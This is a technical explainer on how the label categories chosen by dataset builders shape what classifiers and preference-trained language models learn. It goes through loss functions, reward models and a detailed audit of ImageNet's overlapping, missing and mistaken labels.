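# How the categories chosen by dataset builders shape the concepts that models learn

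## What is a label ontology, and what part of it reaches the model?

A label ontology is the set of categories that a dataset uses, along with their names, definitions, boundaries, level of detail and relations. In supervised machine learning, someone gathers examples, chooses the categories, and has people or other models assign a category to each example. A training program then adjusts a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs filed under nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Chatbots are trained on a related kind of label late in their training, when annotators compare two answers and mark the better one, often under a heading such as "helpful" or "harmless".

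Dataset builders chose those categories and could have chosen others. How much their choice affects the finished model depends first on which parts of the ontology are used in the training computation, and a surprising amount of it is left out.

### The decisions inside an ontology

Someone building a dataset from a folder of animal photographs first decides which categories exist. If there are categories for dogs and cats but none for foxes, every fox photograph must be removed or given another label. Each category needs a name and a boundary that settles whether, for example, a stuffed toy beagle or a wolf hybrid counts as a dog. The builder also chooses the granularity, which is how finely the labels divide the examples, such as one label for "dog" or 120 labels for 120 breeds. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) measures granularity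 as the total number of classes. Categories may nest, with the subclass "beagle" inside the superclass "dog", or they may form a flat list. The builder also decides whether one example may carry several labels. If only one is allowed, an annotator labelling a photograph of a dog asleep on a sofa has to choose between "dog" and "sofa".

The partition is the way the labels divide the examples into groups. It doesn't include the labels' names, so two datasets that group the same photographs in the same way have the same partition, even if one is labeled in English and the other in Finnish. If an example can have more than one label, each combination of labels forms its own group, so three yes-or-no tags can produce eight groups.

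### From a photograph to a loss

An image classifier starts from an input $x$, a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. The layers of the network transform $x$ into a vector $h$, the representation. For each class $c$ the network also holds a vector $a_c$ of the same length, and it multiplies the two to get a score, $z_c = a_c \cdot h$. With $K$ classes there are $K$ scores. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

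$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The label enters as a list of $K$ numbers, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. This is a one-hot label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains why programmers don't just number the classes 1, 2, 3: cats, chickens and dogs have no natural order, and the numbering would supply one. Training then tries to make the cross-entropy loss small:

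$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

where $y_k$ is the label's entry for class $k$. With a one-hot label every term but one vanishes, leaving $L = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$.

Labels shape representations through the training loss. Suppose a picture shows a beagle, and the model gives the classes beagle, terrier and teapot scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is $p_k - y_k$, so a training step pushes the beagle score up in proportion to 0.33 and the other two down in proportion to 0.24 and 0.09. Through backpropagation, the step also changes the earlier layers, moving the picture's representation towards the beagle vector and away from the terrier and teapot vectors.

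The formula also accepts labels that are not one-hot. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a picture that might show a dog or a fox, which is labeled with 0.5 in each position. However, the dataset builder has to supply these values, and usually doesn't.

### What the formula leaves out

The loss refers to position 1, not to the word "beagle", so swapping the names or replacing them with nonsense changes none of the numbers in the calculation. Akmandor, Ortiz and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *SECRET* with a dataset whose labels are "long-term methods", "short-term methods" and "no use". An ordinary learning algorithm would arrive at the same classifier if these were renamed "class 1", "class 2" and "class 3", although any reader can tell that the first two original labels are closer to each other than to "no use". They supplied the missing meaning as word vectors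 for the label names, and they report accuracy gains of up to 14.0% over classifiers without them.

The hierarchy is lost in the same way. Suppose two networks both give the beagle picture a 0.6 probability of being a beagle, but one puts 0.39 on terrier and 0.01 on teapot, while the other puts 0.01 on terrier and 0.39 on teapot. Both have a loss of 0.51. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard setup as "agnostic of relationships between classes". The hierarchy affects training only if someone builds it in by changing the label vectors, the loss or the architecture.

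One of Bertinetto and colleagues' methods replaces the one-hot label with a soft one, in which class $A$ gets a share proportional to $e^{-\beta d(A,C)}$. Here $C$ is the correct class, $d$ is the distance between the two classes in the hierarchy, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the shares fall off. If beagle and terrier are under "dog", teapot is under "crockery", and $\beta$ is 4, the beagle's label becomes roughly 0.87 for beagle, 0.12 for terrier and 0.02 for teapot. The two networks now have different losses, 0.63 for the one that leans towards terrier and 1.00 for the one that leans towards teapot. The researchers' other method splits each class probability into a chain of steps down the tree (is it a dog, and if so, is it a beagle?) and weights the steps differently. With all the weights equal to 1, it is the same as ordinary cross-entropy.

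So an ordinary classifier receives only the partition, meaning which pictures share a label. The choice of categories, their boundaries, their granularity and the rule on overlap all reach the classifier because each changes that partition. The names and nesting of the categories do not reach it, so if it treats beagles and terriers as similar, the similarity came from the pixels or from earlier training.

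Category names can, however, affect the labels before training starts, because annotators read them. If a category is called "hound" instead of "hunting dog", annotators will categorize some photographs differently, and the network will be trained on the resulting grouping.

### Preference pairs

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece in a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller datasets. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply prompts $x$ with example responses $y$, and training raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model $\pi$ gives to the response.

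Preference data come next. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, with a mark saying which response the annotator judged better. Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score $r(x,y)$. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, it is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the final internal state into one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$:

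$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the training loss is $-\log P$. This is softmax and cross-entropy again, with two entries instead of $K$. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference between the scores matters. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the loss doesn't determine whether a response is good in absolute terms. One of two answers to a prompt is labeled "chosen" even when both are very bad.

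The developer can then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises DPO as using $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant.

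A company may have collected ten thousand pairs under the heading "harmless", but each training record contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The heading is in a file name or the annotators' instructions. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), such data encode the probability of preferring one response over another in a given context, however the comparisons came about. If the company swapped the headings "helpful" and "harmless" after annotation, a reward model trained on all the pairs together would be the same. Swapping them before annotation would change the reward model, because the annotators would make different choices.

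The heading therefore affects the model through the annotators' choices, which other things also influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardAnything* that many public datasets don't document their criteria. The reward model has to fit whatever pattern separates preferred answers from rejected ones, and length is a well-known candidate. If the less harmful answers also tend to be longer, the pairs alone don't show whether the annotators were asked to judge harm or length.

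### Two routes of influence

A developer can also put the category's name or definition into the text that the model processes. For example, Yu and colleagues built a reward model whose score depends on a written principle as well as on the prompt and the response, so the ranking of two answers can reverse when the principle changes from "be concise" to "give detailed examples". They wrote 200 such principles and found that existing reward models adapted poorly to unfamiliar ones.

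An ontology can thus influence a model by two routes. In the partition route, the categories matter only through which examples they group together or which response they cause to win. In the description route, the words themselves are part of the input, so what the model learned about them in pretraining also affects the result. For a value such as honesty, these words are its value description, meaning the name and written definition that a dataset or developer gives it.

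Renaming the labels has an effect here, unlike on the partition route. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) replaced meaningful label names with uninformative ones in prompts that asked language models to classify texts from examples. Every model did worse, and the drop was steep on a dataset of emotions. The models still improved with more examples, so the grouping also carried information. Work on reward models suggests that the specific wording matters too. In a preliminary test, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that principles the models had written for themselves barely helped, while a filtered set improved the rewards significantly.

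Value descriptions can be very short. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on named principles, has 1,414 distinct principles, and 55% of them are a single word, such as "clarity". One word defines very little, so a model that applies it correctly presumably relies on what it learned in earlier training.

### How many bits a label carries

The partition passes only a little information to the model with each label, and information theory measures it in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label that picks one of $K$ equally common categories carries $\log_2 K$ bits. Among photographs of dogs, a label that picks one of 120 equally common breeds carries $\log_2 120$, or about 6.9 bits. The label "dog" carries none, because it is the same for every picture in that set. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce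 human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) uses this scale to describe its training sets, where eight classes give at most three bits per image.

These figures are upper limits. If half the dogs were beagles and the rest were divided equally among the other 119 breeds, the average label would carry only about 4.4 bits.

A preference pair has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most 1 bit. Annotators often provide more, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for each response. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected, which makes a 5 against a 2 look the same as a 3 against a 2. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, but the responses have only 24 possible orders. The whole ranking therefore carries at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, rather than 6.

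None of this limits what a network can take from the photograph or the text itself, which contains vastly more information than its label.

### When has a model acquired a concept?

People can mean different things when they say that a network "has the concept" of a beagle, or of honesty. The plainest sense is behavioural, meaning that the model's answers change where the concept applies and stay the same where it doesn't. Bhatia and colleagues measure values this way by asking a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. They collect five answers to each question and have another language model classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's value on a topic is its average mix of stances. Such a test shows how the model answers those questions, but not what happens inside it to produce the answers.

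To build a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, collects its internal representations $h$, and trains a simple classifier $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ to predict the concept from them, where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ is typically softmax. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily accessible form. It doesn't show that the network uses it, a limitation that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as central. Probes can even recover a property that was useless for the task the network learned. High accuracy also isn't always evidence about the network, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the original score. A probe also needs labelled examples, so whoever builds it brings a second set of categories to the experiment.

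Comparing distances between representations doesn't require training another classifier. Mehta and Bonner computed how dissimilar a network's responses were for every pair of images, then checked whether the ranking of those dissimilarities matched the ranking in human brain scans, macaque brain recordings or people's similarity judgments. When they plotted the responses along the two main directions of variation, images from four broad classes overlapped in a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels but separated in a similar network trained from scratch on just the four labels.

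A transfer test checks whether what a network learned is useful for other tasks. Hong and colleagues train a network on fine labels, fine-tune it on coarse ones, and compare it on new images with one trained only on the coarse labels. If the first network learned something reusable from the fine labels, it should do better.

These tests can produce different results. A network trained with the single label "dog" gives the same answer for every breed, so it fails a behavioural test for "beagle", but a probe may still find the breed in its representations.

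Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it relies on the information a probe has found. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one such method, amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the probe's direction $w$ from the representation $h$, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} w$, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered, although deletion can also damage neighbouring concepts. If it doesn't, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

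*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper on when such attributions are warranted, argues that they are better supported when several kinds of evidence agree. Its example is an internal feature of a language model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and that changes the model's output when researchers amplify it. Even this evidence supports only the limited claim that the model recognises the bridge and uses that information across the variations tested. Amplifying a feature far beyond its normal range is also weak evidence about what it does within that range.

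## How were ImageNet's categories chosen, and which errors follow from them?

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, which groups English words that share a meaning into synsets. Each synset has a short definition and a place in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". The builders wanted photographs for most English nouns, and by August 2014 they had 14,197,122 photographs under 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

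Most research uses a smaller set of 1,000 categories, often called ImageNet-1k, which the same team assembled for a yearly competition. It has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The full collection also had many categories for people, which caused different problems. From here on, "ImageNet" means the smaller set. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers compare models on the validation images, which most audits have also checked.

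### How a photograph got its label

For each synset, the team typed its words into several image search engines. To get more results, they added a word from a broader synset if that word also appeared in the original synset's definition, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, this step already settled the label, because a photograph that came back for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet.

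Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, then filtered the results. They saw a grid of candidate photographs with the synset's definition and a Wikipedia link, and ticked every picture that contained the object, whatever else was in view. Several workers voted on each picture. After at least ten people had voted on each picture in a first batch, an algorithm calculated how much agreement each category needed, which meant more votes for "Burmese cat" than for "cat".

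Workers answered a yes-or-no question about whether a picture showed one category, rather than saying what it showed. They didn't know what the other 999 categories were. Someone asked whether a small scruffy dog is a Norfolk terrier has little reason to say no, especially if they don't know that ImageNet has 23 other terriers.

Tsipras and colleagues measured how much this mattered using 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image, they collected about 14 possible labels from the top predictions of ten models plus the ImageNet label. They then asked new workers ImageNet's original yes-or-no question about one label at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. They often accepted as many as ten classes for an image in which they saw only one object. When the researchers showed the most likely labels side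 by side and asked for one label per object, the workers chose far fewer. Much of the confusion therefore came from how the question was asked, and not just from workers' limited knowledge of dog breeds.

### Choosing the thousand

In 2010, the competition's first year, the team drew synsets at random from those ImageNet then covered and removed the obscure ones by hand. They changed 321 of the categories in 2011, when competitors also had to locate the object in the picture, which is hard for a category like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list hasn't changed since.

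About 120 of ImageNet's categories, or 12%, are dog breeds. PASCAL VOC, the benchmark that came before ImageNet, had a single category for dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds, while Tsipras and colleagues put 130 classes in a group called "Dogs", apparently by including wild relatives such as wolves and foxes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, count 127 breeds of domestic animals, but that includes cats and chickens. A network that has to tell so many dog breeds apart can make more kinds of error, whether or not the task also gives it better features.

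The team chose categories differently for a contest in finding every object in a scene. Most of the contest's 200 categories were basic-level, the level at which people usually name things, and the team merged the species of birds into "bird". They wanted categories that people would find easy to identify and label.

The selection of wild animals is lopsided too. Luccioni and Rolnick point out that ImageNet has 93 classes of mammals and 27 of insects, although biologists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species. Only one of the sixty eagle species, the bald eagle, has a class.

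To prevent overlap, the team required that no category be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy. Because "beagle" was on the list, "dog" could not be. But the rule concerned only positions in the hierarchy, so two synsets on separate branches could both be included even if they fit the same photograph.

### Two classes for one thing

ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglasses" and "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays and can start a fire. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found that the team lost this definition while building the dataset, and that both classes now contain pictures of sunglasses. This probably happened because a search for "sunglass" mostly returns sunglasses, and workers who saw them labeled "sunglass" accepted the label.

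"Laptop" and "notebook" have the same problem for a different reason. WordNet defines one as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and the other as a small compact portable computer, and any difference between the words has mostly faded. Tsipras and colleagues also found that the Wikipedia links given to the workers for these two classes overlapped. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, on the training images of both classes. OpenCLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the written class names. It classified 36% of the "laptop" images as laptops and 45% as notebooks. For the "notebook" images, the figures were 17% and 66%.

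*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) lists several more pairs of classes that it treats as one, including "missile" with "projectile, missile" and "monitor" with "screen". No classifier can tell such classes apart by recognising the object, because both labels name the same object.

### One class inside another

ImageNet has classes for both "tusker" and "African elephant". A tusker is an animal with tusks, and most African elephants have tusks, so a photograph of an African elephant usually fits both classes. The rule against overlap evidently did not exclude this pair.

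Some classes overlap in only one direction. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) accept the answer "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, since a tusker could be a boar. Vasudevan and colleagues' list includes other one-way cases: a coffee mug is a cup, a bathtub is a tub, and Siberian huskies and malamutes are Eskimo dogs. Experts recruited by Luccioni and Rolnick judged that 11.9% of the wild-animal classes overlap with another class. For example, a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, but "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes. The experts found another 11.5% of the wild-animal classes unclear. "Kite", for instance, refers to different birds in different parts of the world.

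Kisel and colleagues tried to find all the troublesome groups of classes, including those where one object is part of another or where the objects nearly always appear together. They found 48 groups containing 151 classes. OpenCLIP was right on 73.5% of the validation images for these classes and 86.6% for the rest. Some of that gap arises because the researchers started their search from classes on which another model had done badly.

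The most obvious faults in ImageNet's ontology are duplicate classes and classes that contain other classes, but these overlaps explain few model errors. Peychev and colleagues sorted the top-1 errors of 962 models, meaning cases where a model's highest-scoring class differs from the ImageNet label. Overlapping classes accounted for at most 8.5% of these errors in any model.

### Several objects, one label

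Far more errors come from giving each photograph exactly one label. Kisel and colleagues show a picture from the class "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a space bar, a monitor, a printer and a desk. If a model answers "desk", the benchmark counts this as an error, even though the picture contains a desk.

In Tsipras and colleagues' sample, 2,156 of the 10,000 images contained objects from more than one class. The models' top-1 accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on these images than on the whole sample. When the researchers counted any object in the image as a correct answer, the gap almost disappeared. For 650 of the images, most workers thought the main object was different from the one in the ImageNet label.

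More careful annotation wouldn't have produced a single right answer for many of these pictures, because objects from different categories often appear together. "Car wheel" and "sports car" are both classes, as are "sea anemone" and "anemone fish". The no-ancestor rule allows such pairs because a wheel is a part of a car, not a kind of car.

Estimates of the share of images that need more than one label have tended to rise as annotators have labelled more thoroughly. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, an August 2026 relabelling of ImageNet's validation set, puts the share at 33.3%. It reports rates of 11.0% to 21.6% from four earlier efforts and attributes the difference to its own exhaustive labelling.

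The earlier methods explain much of the gap. Tsipras and colleagues showed their workers only ImageNet's own labels and labels that some model had proposed. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) did the same with six models. Where all six predicted the ImageNet label, it was kept without human review, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 images for people to label. A desk in the background would stay off the list if no model proposed it.

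Collecting new photographs by the same procedure doesn't reduce the share of images with several valid labels. ImageNetV2 is a later test set whose makers repeated the original steps. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds several valid labels on about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, compared with about 16% for ImageNet. The real difference may be smaller, because an earlier team that checked 1,000 random images found 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for ImageNet.

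Missing labels are the largest source of error the audits have identified. Peychev and colleagues find that they account for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.

### Distinctions that the annotators could not draw

To test how well people without training sort wild animals by species, Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 wildlife classes. All the experts had at least graduate-level experience of the animals. They found 12.3% of the images wrongly labelled, even though the researchers settled ties in favour of the label. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. It was also higher for classes that name a single species (15.5%) than for broader classes (9.2%).

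The worst case is the black-footed ferret, a rare, nocturnal animal. Only one or two of the 50 validation images labeled as this species show one. Luccioni and Rolnick give both figures in different places, and an expert who worked with Kisel and colleagues found one. Most of the other images show pet ferrets, a different species that people photograph often but that has no ImageNet class.

Class names caused many of the mistakes. "Kit fox" is a species, but a kit is also any young fox, and 92% of the images in that class are wrong, mostly because they show the young of other species. The class "goldfinch" is meant for a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its images are wrong, mostly because they show the American goldfinch. About half the images of "leaf beetles" are wrong, and most of those show some other beetle on a leaf, often a ladybug, which has its own class. WordNet defines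 "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but OpenCLIP classified 24% of the training images for that class as "tiger". Kisel and colleagues trust that figure as an estimate of the share of tigers in the class.

A zoologist could correct these labelling errors without changing the list of categories, but the list made them likely. The builders asked annotators to distinguish between species, and when annotators couldn't tell two apart, they accepted whatever images the search engine returned.

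Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, found five errors, and reported a precision of 99.7%. But the wildlife errors alone come to about 1,650 images, or 3.3% of the whole validation set, which is ten times the error rate they found. The team split one collection at random into validation and test images, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The people who checked the 1,500 images probably also couldn't identify species such as the night snake.

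Some ImageNet photographs have no correct label. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators relabelled 625 of the classes and found that about 5% of the images contained nothing from any ImageNet category. According to Kisel and colleagues, all 50 validation images in the "canoe" class show a kayak, and ImageNet has no class for kayaks.

A mismatch between a category's name and its images has little effect on an ordinary classifier. The classifier never receives the word "canoe", and many of the training images with that label show kayaks, so it can learn to assign kayaks to that category. OpenCLIP, however, uses the name to classify images. It got 48% of the "canoe" images right with that name and 100% when Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak". In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a horse of a certain colour, but in ordinary English it usually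 means a plant. OpenCLIP's accuracy on that category rose from 0% to 98% with the name "common sorrel horse".

### How a model can tell identical classes apart

Even when two classes contain the same objects, accurate models often do much better than guessing between them because of the loss function used in training.

Suppose ImageNet has 1,300 training images of laptops and 1,300 of notebooks. A network that recognises portable computers perfectly, but finds no difference between the two classes, does best by giving each a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, on every picture. Now suppose that one of the two searches happened to return more product photographs on white backgrounds, and that going by the background gives the right label 70% of the time. The network can put 0.7 on the class that the background suggests, and its average loss falls to

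$$-(0.7 \log 0.7 + 0.3 \log 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

The model's accuracy on these pictures rises from 50% to 70%, although it has learned nothing more about computers. Training can lower the loss using any pattern in the data that predicts the labels, so a quirk of a search engine works as well as the shape of a keyboard.

Beyer and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. They used their new labels to calculate how often an unbiased guesser would match the ImageNet label if it knew every correct label for a picture and picked one at random. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the guesser would match the label only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, and VGG-16, an older and weaker network, matched it 60.0% of the time. Beyer and colleagues found that the strongest models beat the guesser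 across the 253 ambiguous classes they examined, and they conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from learning biases in the labelling.

Some of this has a more innocent explanation. A photograph captioned "desktop computer" probably has the computer in the middle, so a model that picks the most prominent object would do better than random guessing without learning anything strange.

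Tsipras and colleagues' results are hard to explain entirely that way. Even when an image's ImageNet label did not name what people saw as the main object, models matched the label much more often than chance. One example is the "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. People tend to name the military uniform as the main object in these pictures. Uniforms are common in pictures from the "pickelhaube" class, but the helmet is rare in pictures from the "military uniform" class, so a model that answers "pickelhaube" whenever it detects a spike will score well.

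Tsipras and colleagues also found pairs of classes that people confused and that no model could separate much better than chance. The image searches had probably mixed the photographs of the two classes so thoroughly that models had no reliable cue to learn.

Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 ImageNet validation images that also appear in the training set under a different label. The builders had evidently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. A large model trained on this data matched the validation label for only 42.5% of the 797 images. But on the subset for which the researchers had full lists of valid labels, 93.4% of its answers were acceptable.

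These problems limit what the benchmark can measure. Beyer and colleagues treated the original ImageNet labels as a model's predictions and scored them against their own new labels, which gave 90.02%. A model with a perfect ImageNet score would therefore also get 90.02% on the new labels. Noisy Student, one of the two models in the desktop computer comparison, got 90.55% with an ImageNet score of only 88.4%. Each extra point on ImageNet came with 0.86 of a point on the new labels among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

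Long training made the problem worse. When Beyer and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, for 900 passes through the data instead of 90, its ImageNet accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy on the new labels fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. They then replaced softmax, in which raising one class's probability lowers the others', with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. They also removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels didn't match a stronger model's predictions. With both changes, 900 passes gave 84.1% on the new labels, so the rule of one label per picture had been lowering the network's accuracy.

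ImageNet scores are still informative. Peychev and colleagues found that severe, unexplained failures make up a smaller share of a model's errors as its top-1 accuracy rises, and Beyer and colleagues' human raters also saw fewer clear mistakes from the better models. But a half-point gap between two top models could easily come from a better fit to an arbitrary boundary.

### How much of the error belongs to the categories?

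Vasudevan and colleagues give the most detailed account of these errors, for a single image model. The model had three billion weights and was first trained on a much larger dataset, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its top answer matched the ImageNet label for 89.5% of images. On 20,000 validation images for which an earlier team had listed all the valid labels, only 676 of its answers still counted as mistakes. Five of the researchers reviewed each of these and debated the cases on which they disagreed. In one case, they identified a yellow car as a taxi by working out the city from a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis there look like.

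They decided that 298 of the 676 were correct answers, unclear cases or pictures with a bad label. That left 378 real mistakes and an accuracy of 97.9%. This suggests that about 8.4 of the original 10.5 errors per 100 images, or four-fifths, came from the labels. The figure is rough because the two accuracies come from different sets of images and the second leaves out pictures with faulty labels. It also doesn't separate the effects of the single-label rule, overlapping classes and plain mislabelling.

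The 378 real mistakes were of four kinds:

| Kind of mistake | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | a wall clock taken for a sundial | 242 |
| Naming the nearest class for something that has none | a chinchilla taken for a hamster | 54 |
| Going by context or misleading cues | "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and monitor but no computer | 52 |
| Missing an unusual example of a class | an odd-looking stove taken for a hamper | 30 |

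Many errors of the first kind count as errors only because the categories are so detailed. If ImageNet had a single class for brass instruments, calling a French horn a cornet would not be an error. Errors of the second kind come from gaps in the list of categories. The choice of categories therefore contributed to up to 296 of the 378 errors, although a better model might have classified these pictures correctly.

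The researchers also rated the severity of the mistakes and called 155 of them "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook a tray of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes occurred on a little under 1 image in 100 and made up about 8% of the model's errors under the original labels. This is the best available estimate of plain model failure, but it applies to a very accurate model. A second strong model gave similar proportions, while real failures make up a larger share of weaker models' errors.

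Peychev and colleagues automated the sorting to apply it to all 962 models. Their program first removes errors due to overlapping classes or missing labels, then checks for the four kinds of mistake in turn, and counts whatever is left as a model failure. Confusion between similar classes explains up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things but at most 50% on manufactured objects, where misleading context matters more. The program always chooses the mildest explanation that fits, which makes the models look better. However, it counted as model failures 62 of the 378 mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues had explained.

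The share of images with a plainly wrong label is harder to estimate. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 5.83% for all of ImageNet. Most audits check only the images where a model disagrees with the label, so they miss any image on which the models have learned the annotators' mistake.

The auditors also have to decide what each category means before they can call a label wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues let the validation photographs define each class, even where this contradicted the dictionary. They merged "weasel", "mink", "polecat" and "black-footed ferret" into one class, so they would count a polecat labelled "weasel" as correct. Kisel and colleagues would count it as an error, because they hired an expert who kept the four classes separate. They found that 44% of the weasels, 68% of the minks, 32% of the polecats and 2% of the black-footed ferrets had the right label.

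Disagreements like this are common. Kisel and colleagues compared the published corrections and found that more than one team had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images. The teams gave identical labels to only 33% of the validation set. The original ImageNet label was correct for nearly 94% of those identically labeled images.

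## Do finer labels make a network learn more features?

Many computer vision researchers have thought that ImageNet's 120 dog breeds make a network better, even though they also give it more ways to be wrong. To tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, the network has to use visual patterns, like the shape of an ear or the texture of a coat, that it could ignore if it only had to recognise dogs. Visual patterns that a network can detect and use are called features, and the extra ones it learns from breed labels may help with other tasks.

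If this is right, even someone who only wants a network to separate cats from dogs should train it on breed labels. In experiments, finer labels often help, but the size of the improvement varies, and sometimes they make the results worse.

### How a coarse label can leave a feature unlearned

Hong and colleagues worked out a mathematical explanation, which they call the hierarchical multi-view model. It has two superclasses, say cats and dogs, each divided into $k$ subclasses, the breeds. All cats share a feature, such as ear shape. Each breed also has its own feature, such as a Persian's coat, which is rare in the dataset because most cats aren't Persians.

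An image in this model is a set of patches, and each patch $x_p$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. It takes one of three forms:

$$x_p = \alpha v_y + \zeta, \qquad x_p = \alpha v_{y,c} + \zeta, \qquad x_p = \zeta$$

Here $v_y$ is the common feature of superclass $y$, $v_{y,c}$ is the feature of its subclass $c$, $\alpha$ is a number close to 1, and $\zeta$ is a little random noise. The feature vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another.

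An easy image has some patches with the common feature, about as many with the subclass feature, and noise everywhere else. A hard image, like a close-up of a cat's fur, lacks the common feature. It also contains distracting faint traces of the other superclass's common feature and one distracting patch of strong noise. The network trains only on easy images but is tested on both kinds.

The network has two layers. Each neuron multiplies every image patch by its weights and passes on the result if it is above a threshold, and a class's score is the sum of its neurons' outputs. The weights start out random, so a few neurons already respond to each feature. Hong and colleagues call these the feature's detector neurons and prove that common and rare features begin with about equally strong detectors. During training, a detector gets stronger whenever its feature appears in an image of the detector's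 class.

Suppose there are ten breeds of cat and ten of dog, and each training step uses ten images of each breed. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", a feature shared by all cats appears in 100 cat images, while a feature found only in Persians appears in ten. The detectors for the shared feature therefore grow about ten times faster than those for the Persian feature.

The slower detectors don't have time to catch up. The gradient on each score shrinks as the prediction approaches the label, and the common feature is enough to bring the prediction close to the label for every training image. By the time the gradient has nearly vanished, the Persian detectors might contribute 0.5 to the score for "cat" while the common detectors contribute 5.

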